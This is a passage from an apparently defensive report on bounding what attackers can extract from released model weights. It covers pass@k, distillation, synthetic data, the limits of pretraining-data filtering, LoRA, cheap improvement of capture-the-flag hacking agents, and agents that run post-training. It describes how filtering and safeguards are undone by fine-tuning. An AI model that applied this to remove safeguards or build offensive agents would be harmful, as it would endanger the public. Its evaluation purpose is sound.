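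*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that GRPO and PPO both remain in wide use. No published comparison appears to rank the newer objectives under equal conditions. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with enough data, GRPO performs as well as any method in a broad class of similar algorithms. If so, large further gains are more likely to come from new information, such as detailed feedback, than from small changes to the objective.

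The choice of training problems also matters. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it does narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, concentrates on problems with few or no successes. When every attempt fails, it still learns by making those wrong answers less likely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model, the results on AIME 2025 were:

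| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After Bayesian Boundary Gating | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The test has only 30 problems, so the last column corresponds to 16, 14 and 19 solved. On the three larger benchmarks, the new method's pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the starting model's. GRPO would be slightly better for someone with a single try, but the new method, or even the starting model, would be better for someone who can check 256 answers.

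### Does the training create ability or surface it?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement could mean that training gave the model a new ability, or that the model now does reliably what the base model could already do occasionally. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues for the second view. Its example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions even though most of the pre-training stayed the same. According to the article, post-training can also teach new skills but is far more efficient at drawing out existing ones.

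In the most influential test of this idea, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with checked rewards, giving each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt (pass@1), but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at pass@128. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

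Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. They concluded that the training makes models more efficient without extending the range of problems they can solve beyond the base model's.

One reply is that the training runs were too short. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, is the best-known product of prolonged training. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested it on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the training data of a similar model. ProRL was 11.4 points ahead of its starting model at pass@1 but 2.1 points behind at pass@128, so longer training had not prevented the crossover.

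But Yang's results also weaken the original finding. Of nine public models tested under common settings, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one showed a statistically significant crossover, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length can also create or hide a crossover, because models tend to give rambling answers before training, and the limit cuts them off. With a generous limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed a crossover, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

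Where crossovers are real, a small minority of problems causes them. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang found that most hard problems became easier, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the original model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. A fall in pass@k can therefore occur alongside real gains on other problems, and it cannot show whether the training created any ability.

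Several other results from 2026 favour the view that training surfaces abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. The paper attributes much of the early gain to better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that the trained model's lead in factual recall also shrinks as the number of attempts approaches 256.

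The evidence for new ability is strongest on tasks with many steps, where a model acts, observes the result and acts again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained models stay ahead of their base models on these tasks as the number of attempts grows, across three training algorithms and several models. Chen and colleagues also found that some mathematics problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. When they trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

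The two views may be closer than they look. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model completes each with probability 0.7. It will finish the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts will usually produce no success, even though the model can already do each step. If training raises the probability per step to 0.95, the model will finish the task more than a third of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a related argument, that training on simpler skills lets models combine them into solutions the base model did not produce. For an upper bound, the ability to complete such tasks counts as a new capability, whatever its origin.

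### Estimating a later ceiling by sampling

If training with checked rewards only brings out abilities a model already has, an evaluator can estimate the model's later ceiling before anyone invents the technique that reaches it. The model's pass@k on the proxy tasks, with a large k, would roughly equal the first-attempt success rate that better training could one day achieve.

The estimate can be far above current performance. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms and found that the trained model's pass@1 remained 42.6 to 43.9 points below the original model's pass@256. The choice of algorithm made little difference, but a better objective could raise pass@1 by more than 40 points starting from the same model. Similarly, the curve that Wallace and colleagues fitted for gpt-oss reaches 75% of the professional hacking challenges at 367 attempts. If later training made those rare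 successes reliable, a single attempt might solve a similar share.

A high pass@k is therefore a useful warning, but a low one is much less reassuring. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the evaluator can rule out only success rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 1.2% for 256 attempts. On long tasks, even a capable model may never succeed before training, and in OpenAI's tests gpt-oss solved none of the cyber ranges without hints. Sampling whole attempts then gives an estimate of zero, so evaluators would also need to test the individual steps.

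Pass@k is nearly meaningless for multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge, because random guessing on a question with four options finds the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time. It works much better for capture-the-flag exercises, where a model is very unlikely to guess the hidden string.

An attacker can also combine better training with repeated attempts. The original model's pass@256 may then no longer be a ceiling, since Bayesian Boundary Gating solved 19 problems against the original model's 16. Sampling the original model also doesn't show what it might learn from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs clearly outperformed the original model even at large numbers of attempts.

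## Synthetic data and stronger teacher models

Training with checked rewards works only if the model sometimes finds a right answer by itself. If it never does, a stronger model can supply the answers. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. Distillation is training a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher can be years newer than the student, so an old model's ceiling can rise when someone else releases a better model.

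### How a pipeline works

DeepSeek built a synthetic dataset of about 800,000 examples while developing its reasoning model R1. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, most of the examples went through these steps:

1. DeepSeek collected seed tasks, mainly problems in mathematics and programming with answers that it could check.
2. The teacher, a partly trained version of R1, wrote several solutions to each problem, including all its reasoning.
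3. An automatic check discarded the wrong solutions. Fixed rules were enough for many problems. For others, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the solution with a reference answer.
4. A filter discarded correct solutions that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages.
5. The student learned to imitate the remaining solutions through supervised fine-tuning, going through the whole set two or three times.

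These steps produced about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 cover writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The full set of about 800,000 examples comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, an average of 5,355 per example. DeepSeek spent 5,000 processor-hours creating it, which it says cost $10,000.

Because of the check in step 3, the dataset depends on the quality of the teacher. By the pass@k formula, a teacher with a 1% chance of solving each task per attempt solves about 15% of the tasks within 16 attempts, while a teacher with a 20% chance solves about 97%.

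The upper-bound claim uses D for the data available to the attacker. A new teacher model enlarges D, so the highest achievable score can rise even if nobody improves the training algorithm or spends more on computation.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

On 20 January 2025, together with R1, DeepSeek released six older models that it had fine-tuned on these examples. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. Their scores on a single attempt were:

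| Starting model | Released | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | September 2024 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
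| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | December 2024 | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |

DeepSeek compares these scores with those of two hosted models, GPT-4o (9.3% on AIME 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%), but not with the starting models' scores. Other measurements give a rough idea of those. Chen and colleagues put the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 7.4% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek measured Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, the official chat version of its predecessor, at 7.9% on AIME 2024.

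The 32-billion-parameter model allows a stricter comparison because DeepSeek trained the same starting weights in two ways. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and 72.6% when it was instead distilled from R1 by learning to imitate it. The distilled version also scored 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

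If an evaluator had used that reinforcement learning run to set an upper bound on Qwen2.5-32B in December 2024, the bound would have rested on a strong method but would have been more than 25 points too low a month later. A teacher model available at the time would not have helped much, since Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, a downloadable reasoning model from November 2024, scored only 50.0% itself. The distilled score is not a ceiling either, because DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to the student models and expects that doing so could improve them substantially.

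Some of these scores may be too high because of contamination, the presence of test questions or their solutions in the training data. AIME 2024 took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its filtering may have missed variants of test questions. It therefore tested R1 on AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of those problems, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 problems. This result supports the score of R1, the teacher, more than the scores of its student models.

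LiveCodeBench offers better evidence about the student models. DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, so they cannot have been in Llama 3.1 8B's pre-training data. Some could still have been in the distillation data, which DeepSeek collected later. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B is less vulnerable to leaks, because any leaked problems in the pre-training text would have helped both.

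An attacker who can download a stronger teacher often has no need for the student. R1 has 671 billion parameters and requires a large server, whereas the 32-billion-parameter student fits on one processor, but the difference hardly matters to a well-funded attacker. In such a case, the upper-bound claim about the student becomes false, but the danger barely increases.

The objection is weaker when the teacher is a hosted model with safeguards. Its owner can block questions about weapons but will want to keep answering questions about mathematics and software. Training on harmless subjects may be enough to improve a student model on other subjects. Only about 1% of DeepSeek's distillation examples were science questions, yet the distilled Qwen2.5-32B scored higher on GPQA Diamond, which consists entirely of science questions, than the version trained by reinforcement learning.

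### Why imitation had looked like a dead end

Less than two years earlier, the leading study of the subject, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), had trained three open models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy.

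An evaluator who relied on this study could have left distillation out of a test altogether. The later work differed in several ways:

| | ChatGPT imitation, 2023 | R1 distillation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and 13B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, 1.5B to 70B |
| Amount of data | At most 150 million tokens | About 4.3 billion tokens |
| Content | Conversations on all subjects | 75% mathematics and programming, with full reasoning |
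| Selection | Removal of duplicates and text in other languages | Removal of wrong and unreadable solutions |

Gudibande and colleagues had anticipated part of this. When they trained a student on about 6,000 synthetic factual questions and answers about Wikipedia subjects, it quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that narrow type of question. They also found that a better base model helped far more than additional imitation data. DeepSeek had much better base models and concentrated on a few subjects, so its success is compatible with their results. It also had thousands of tokens of working for each problem, which ChatGPT's 2023 answers mostly lacked. No experiment separates these causes, so it is hard to say which a future teacher would need to improve.

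The older criticism still applies to broad factual knowledge. A few thousand worked solutions can teach a student model to check its own algebra, but a model that learns facts by imitation can learn only those that appear in its training data.

### Distillation for hacking exercises

Two August 2025 projects by a team from Amazon and Monash University applied distillation to capture-the-flag exercises. Competitions often take their target systems offline afterwards, which leaves a teacher model with nothing to practise on. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated the systems instead, using 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved a challenge. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 played the competitor, and another, which could see the write-up, played the target computer and gave occasional hints.

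The team kept attempts that ended with the correct flag and passed several checks for consistency. After it dropped the longest ones, 9,464 remained for supervised fine-tuning. The students' success rates on a single attempt were:

| Student | All 323 test challenges, before and after | Cybench's 40 challenges, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 14.9% → 25.7% | 5.0% → 17.5% |
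| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.2% → 27.9% | 10.0% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% → 29.1% | 12.5% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% → 33.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% |

The Qwen2.5 rows show older models improving with a newer teacher. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, six months before DeepSeek-V3-0324 came out.

The second project, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, used 658 real challenges, which an automated pipeline had made runnable again. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder solved 274 of them, and the team kept at most two solutions to each, 486 in total. Training on these raised Qwen3-32B by 9.9 points to 31.9%. This was 1.5 points below the result from the simulated attempts, which used about 20 times as many examples. Solutions that worked on real systems may be more useful for training than simulated ones, or the extra examples in the larger dataset may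 have added little.

The teachers in CTF-Dojo also received write-ups as hints where available, which raised their success rate by up to 64% in relative terms. The team removed the hints before training the students on the resulting solutions, some of which the teachers might not have found unaided. Competitors publish new write-ups every year, so this source of data grows even without better teachers.

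To avoid contamination, Zhuo and colleagues excluded all write-ups from competitions that the tests draw on, and the CTF-Dojo team removed three overlapping challenges. Solutions to the test challenges may still have been in the models' pre-training text, but those would have raised the scores before fine-tuning too.

OpenAI, by contrast, gained at most four points when it trained gpt-oss for such exercises, partly on successful attempts by a stronger model. The models' different starting points probably explain much of the gap. The Cyber-Zero recordings follow the format of the EnIGMA scaffold, and the tests used an improved version of it. A seven-billion-parameter model that others had already specialised for software repair went from 0% to 46.2% on the high-school challenges. The initial score of exactly zero suggests that it could not operate the scaffold at all before training. gpt-oss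 was already well trained and had less of this kind of skill left to gain.

Zhuo and colleagues also counted one attempt per challenge, while OpenAI reported pass@12, which improves less when training only makes a model succeed more often on challenges it could already sometimes solve. Cybench is also small, so Qwen3-32B's rise from 5.0% to 17.5% means it solved seven challenges instead of two.

The Amazon results show that distillation can quickly bring a neglected model up to its teacher's level. They do not contradict OpenAI's results, because gpt-oss was already close to its teacher's level.

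### Adding knowledge from a small set of documents

Mathematics and hacking exercises mostly test skill, but much of the concern in biology is about specific facts. Practice cannot teach a model a fact that was never in its training data. An attacker might have documents containing those facts, but language models learn inefficiently from text that appears only a few times in training.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, found a way round this with ordinary books and articles. They tested whether Llama 3 8B could answer multiple-choice questions from memory about 265 texts totalling 1.3 million tokens. Training on the texts themselves made the model slightly worse, and training on many paraphrases of them helped only a little.

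Their own method, EntiGraph, asks a model to list the people, places and concepts in a document and then to write about how pairs and triples of them relate. With GPT-4 as the writer, it expanded the collection 350-fold, to 455 million tokens. Llama's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, about 80% of the improvement it got from being able to look up the texts. Llama also outscored GPT-4, which had written its training data and scored 51.3% from memory.

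The questions had four options, so guessing would give 25%. Contamination is less of a concern than usual, because the researchers chose texts that even GPT-4 had learned poorly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same result, also using GPT-4 to write the synthetic data.

Yang and colleagues argue that the method rearranges knowledge without creating any. If one passage connects A to B and another connects B to C, a synthetic passage can state the link between A and C, which the student would otherwise miss. Their mathematical model of this process predicts that accuracy after t rounds of synthetic text follows

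Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t).

Here p is the share of relations that the source texts state directly, and C governs how many more a reader could deduce from them. The sum runs over groups of relations, where μ(k) is the share in group k and a_k is the rate at which synthetic text covers that group. As t grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and accuracy levels off at p + C. More synthetic text brings a model closer to that limit, but only new source documents can raise it.

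A developer who wants to put an upper bound on a model's knowledge has to consider both which documents an attacker could obtain and how much computation the attacker could buy. A stronger teacher model could also add its own knowledge to the synthetic data, unless its safeguards prevent this.

### Filtered models and the amount of later training

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents from its pre-training text, as OpenAI partly did for gpt-oss. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, provide the strongest published evidence that this can withstand fine-tuning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text automatically filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, with no apparent loss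 of ability in other subjects.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on fairly harmless topics that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version.

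The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers over about 10,000 steps. The models still resisted recovering the missing knowledge, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The claim holds for that amount of training, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is small. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at an illustrative $3 per processor-hour. They note that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, and they consider it likely that other attacks would work better. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Synthetic data could reduce that difficulty. The attack also used the papers unaltered, which was the least effective approach in the EntiGraph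 experiments.

Filtering also didn't stop a model from making good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave it one. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with access to such passages. A score measured without a search tool is therefore a poor estimate of the most an attacker with one could achieve, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could also search for the same material directly.

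Two studies from late 2026 suggest that filtering alone may be easier to undo than the figure of 305 million tokens implies. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text of four small models. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried adding suppression, in which about one training step in 50 makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

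| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, filtering alone delayed recovery by only 100,000 tokens, about one part in 200,000 of its pre-training data. Suppression increased the delay twentyfold, to two million tokens, and its advantage grew with model size. Two million tokens is still a small amount for fine-tuning.

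These figures do not refute O'Brien and colleagues, who studied larger models and tested their answers to questions. A model can learn to predict the vocabulary and phrasing of medical papers long before it learns their facts. On medical questions, the suppressed models still did worse than those that were only filtered, even after Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past the point of recovery in the table. The choice of measure can therefore greatly change how strong a filter appears, and a developer could make a bound look much firmer by choosing the more favourable measure.

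*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is a more direct challenge. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins instead of from text. The study concludes that fine-tuning can reverse filtering in these models "at relatively low cost", and its authors withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because of the potential for misuse. The result may not hold for models trained on text, but it shows that resistance to fine-tuning in one kind of model is weak evidence about another.

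Filtered models might relearn quickly for at least two reasons. Filters miss documents, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that accurate labels are hard to obtain at the scale of pre-training. Filtered models also keep a good deal of related knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that they are only marginally worse than unfiltered models at recognising text from the removed field, and that the difference shrinks as models grow.

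A defensible claim about a filtered model would therefore specify how much and what kind of later training the model withstood, which test was used, and whether the attacker could look things up.

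## Adapting a model with less data, money and skill

The cost of bringing a released model to a given score falls over time, so an upper bound that covers only people with few resources can expire even if nobody finds a way to reach a higher score. Let K(s, t) be the minimum cost of bringing the model to score s at time t. A claim that people with budget B can't reach the threshold score T holds while K(T, t) > B. Suppose K(T, t) is $160,000 at release and halves every year. Someone with $1 million can reach the threshold at release, but someone with $10,000 has to wait four years.

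A hobbyist who can pay for a training run may still lack good examples, or the experience to choose the settings and fix a failed run. Researchers have been reducing the data, money and skill required, mostly for commercial and scientific reasons.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in a model, needs far more memory than running the model. For each weight, the training software typically also stores a gradient (which indicates how to change the weight), two running averages and a more precise copy. The total is about 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for running the model. Fully fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model therefore takes roughly 512 gigabytes of memory, or seven 80-gigabyte processors, while running it takes only one.

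Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction, called an adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The constant α sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million parameters. With a rank r of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many as W. Only A and B need the extra storage that training requires, so the 32-billion-parameter model now takes about 68 gigabytes to train, which just fits on one processor.

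Two years later, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, compressed the frozen weights to four bits each. This let them fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU instead of needing more than 780 gigabytes of memory.

LoRA saves less computation than memory. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells training services, calculates that full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications for each token and each N-by-N matrix, while LoRA takes 2N² + 6Nr. With the numbers above, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiplications instead of 50.3 million, or 67% as many. It therefore cuts the computing bill by only about a third, but it greatly reduces the number of processors needed at once.

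An evaluator needs to know whether the cheap method also gives a worse model. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using up to about 20 billion tokens of text, and the first half of their title states the result. Thinking Machines Lab then trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning under certain conditions:

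- The adapter has to cover all layers of the network. Hu and colleagues had recommended adapting only the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, and many later papers did the same. That version learned markedly less, even with as many trainable parameters.
- The training data must not contain more information than the adapter can hold. Beyond that point, learning slows down.
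- The batches, meaning the groups of examples that the model processes before each update, must not be too large.

A developer who tested a model in 2023 by adapting only its attention layers would have underestimated the score it could reach, and an outsider could now get a higher score at little extra cost.

A rough calculation can indicate whether a dataset fits in a LoRA adapter. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that text contains at most about one bit per token, and cites earlier work in which networks stored two bits per parameter. At that rate, a rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 0.70 billion parameters, could hold about 1.4 billion bits. The 455 million tokens of synthetic text in the EntiGraph experiments would fit, but DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of distillation data might not, so LoRA could be a poor substitute for full training in a test with that much data.

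Reinforcement learning needs a much smaller adapter, because each attempt yields only about one bit of information, whether it passed or failed. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments on mathematics, even an adapter of rank 1 matched full training. The company predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from 5.3 million attempts. This would still be expensive, because the model would have to generate all of those attempts.

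According to The Kaitchup's newsletter issue *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems*, the software company Hugging Face only partially replicated the rank-1 finding with the small model SmolLM3.

These results also lower the skill that training requires. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A beginner could waste many runs discovering that. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the company's free training library, turns the findings into simple instructions. In October 2025 Thinking Machines Lab also launched Tinker, which timkellogg.me's *ThinkyMachines* (2025) describes as an interface meant to make LoRA training easy. A company that runs a hosted service can refuse customers who want to train a hacking model, but no one can screen the users of a free library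 in this way.

### A thousand examples, or one

Two projects from early 2025 cut the amount of data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and kept 1,000 that were well written, difficult and varied. A Google model supplied the reasoning for each answer. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, chose about 800 mathematics problems with carefully written solutions. Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat version of a model that DeepSeek had also used for distillation:

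| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| LIMO | about 800 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's distillation from R1 | about 800,000 | 72.6% |

s1 solved 17 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and LIMO solved 19. The s1 score includes the effect of software that, during use, makes the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise stop. Even so, training on a thousandth of DeepSeek's data achieved most of the result.

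Training on the 1,000 examples took 7 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. Training on all 59,000 took 394 and brought little further improvement. At the illustrative $2 per hour used earlier for gpt-oss, the smaller run costs $14 and the larger one $788. The $14 excludes the work of collecting and sorting the questions, but once someone has published a good set of 1,000 examples, others can use it without the money or judgment that went into making it.

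Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, mainly with group-relative policy optimization. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on about 1,200 problems. The model attempted the one problem over and over, so the small dataset did not mean little training. All but 8.6 points of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

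A model cannot learn competition mathematics from one problem, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) measured how little training is needed to bring out such an ability, by training a few randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand closed 95%, according to the summary in tianpan.co's *Capability Elicitation vs. Prompt Engineering* (2026).

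The number of parameters here measures information rather than expense, since training even 100 parameters still means running the whole model on every example. But the number helps to explain why a single demonstration could unlock most of a password-locked model's hidden skill. *Bits That Count* proposes using the amount of information to test whether training elicited an ability or taught it. Training counts as eliciting the ability if a few bits from one example unlock much of the model's best performance, and as teaching it if the model needs a great deal more information.

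An upper bound on what a poorly resourced group can do with a model depends on whether the dangerous skill is already latent in the weights. If it is, a small budget hardly limits the group, and a developer should expect hobbyists to get nearly as far as professionals. If the skill depends on facts missing from the weights, the group still has to find documents that contain them.

#### Random rewards

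These results do not carry over reliably from one model to another. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers. Random rewards brought little improvement to Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models or made them worse.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can only have strengthened something the model already tended to do. Shao and colleagues point in particular to the code that Qwen2.5-Math often writes while it reasons. The model cannot run this code, but its answers are more often correct when they include it. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%.

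Much of the evidence for cheap training comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, including the main one-example result, s1 and LIMO. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab used a Llama model for its first reinforcement learning experiments.

The source of an improvement doesn't matter to the upper-bound claim, but it makes results on other models hard to predict. A developer who sees that a cheap technique does nothing for a Llama model cannot assume that it will do nothing for a Qwen model, and a spectacular result on Qwen may be little evidence of what the technique will do for gpt-oss. A tester could find out how much of a gain depends on the data by doing a run with random rewards, which costs about as much as a real one.

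### Hacking agents on a $36 budget

The studies above measure harmless skills. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far someone with very little money could improve a hacking agent. The team, based mostly at Princeton University, limited the attacker to 8 H100 GPU-hours, which it priced at less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model, outside data or expert advice. The team ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct in an existing scaffold and tested this agent on 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a high-school competition.

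The unmodified agent solved 58% of the challenges with one attempt at each. The best method within the budget raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

In that method, the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions for the next one, without any training. The budget covered up to 15 rounds. Part of the gain comes from having 15 tries instead of one, but rewriting the instructions also worked better than repeating the original prompt. Pass@k measured by repeating the same prompt therefore understates what a persistent attacker can get from the same weights.

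Wei and colleagues also tested fine-tuning. They ran the agent once on 54 separate practice challenges and trained the model on the 33 successful attempts. Five passes over this small dataset improved the agent's performance on the test challenges at every number of attempts they measured. Ten passes made its solutions less varied, so it did worse when it had many attempts.

Collecting the attempts, training on them and running the test once used 7.1 of the 8 processor-hours, which left enough for about three more attempts per challenge. Training was a poor use of that much processor time. Training also needed 16 processors at once for about a quarter of an hour, and LoRA would have reduced that requirement.

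An attacker cannot always keep trying on a live system, however, because a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues treat this case as a single attempt, for which the attacker has to prepare beforehand. Fine-tuning could then help more than its modest result suggests.

None of these techniques was new in 2025. Researchers had been training models on their own successful attempts since at least 2022, and repeated sampling and prompt revision were also familiar. An upper bound of 58% for this agent would therefore have been wrong from the day it was set. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and publish the evidence that it has stopped. This costs $36, so developers have little reason to skip it.

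The result rests on only 36 challenges, which are easy by professional standards. On the other hand, the attacker in the study is unusually restricted. A real attacker could browse the web, read the failed attempts personally or use a stronger model as a teacher.

### AI agents that carry out post-training

All of these methods still need a person who can set up the training, notice when it goes wrong and decide what to try next. AI agents have begun to do this work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code, training data or suggested method. PostTrainBench combines four base models with seven tests of mathematics, science, programming, use of software tools, creative writing and health advice.

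In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at programming. It found a public dataset, wrote a training script and filtered out examples that resembled the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, was too slow and hit a time limit. The agent cut the dataset to 20,000, completed the training, traced an error to a missing file and used the remaining time for a final run on 30,000. Gemma's test score rose from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours. The agent's fees came to $4.62, and renting the processor for the full ten hours would cost up to about $30.

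The overall scores in March 2026, weighted towards the harder tests, were:

| Model or agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, plain prompt | 7.5% |
| Base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official versions from the models' developers | 51.1% |

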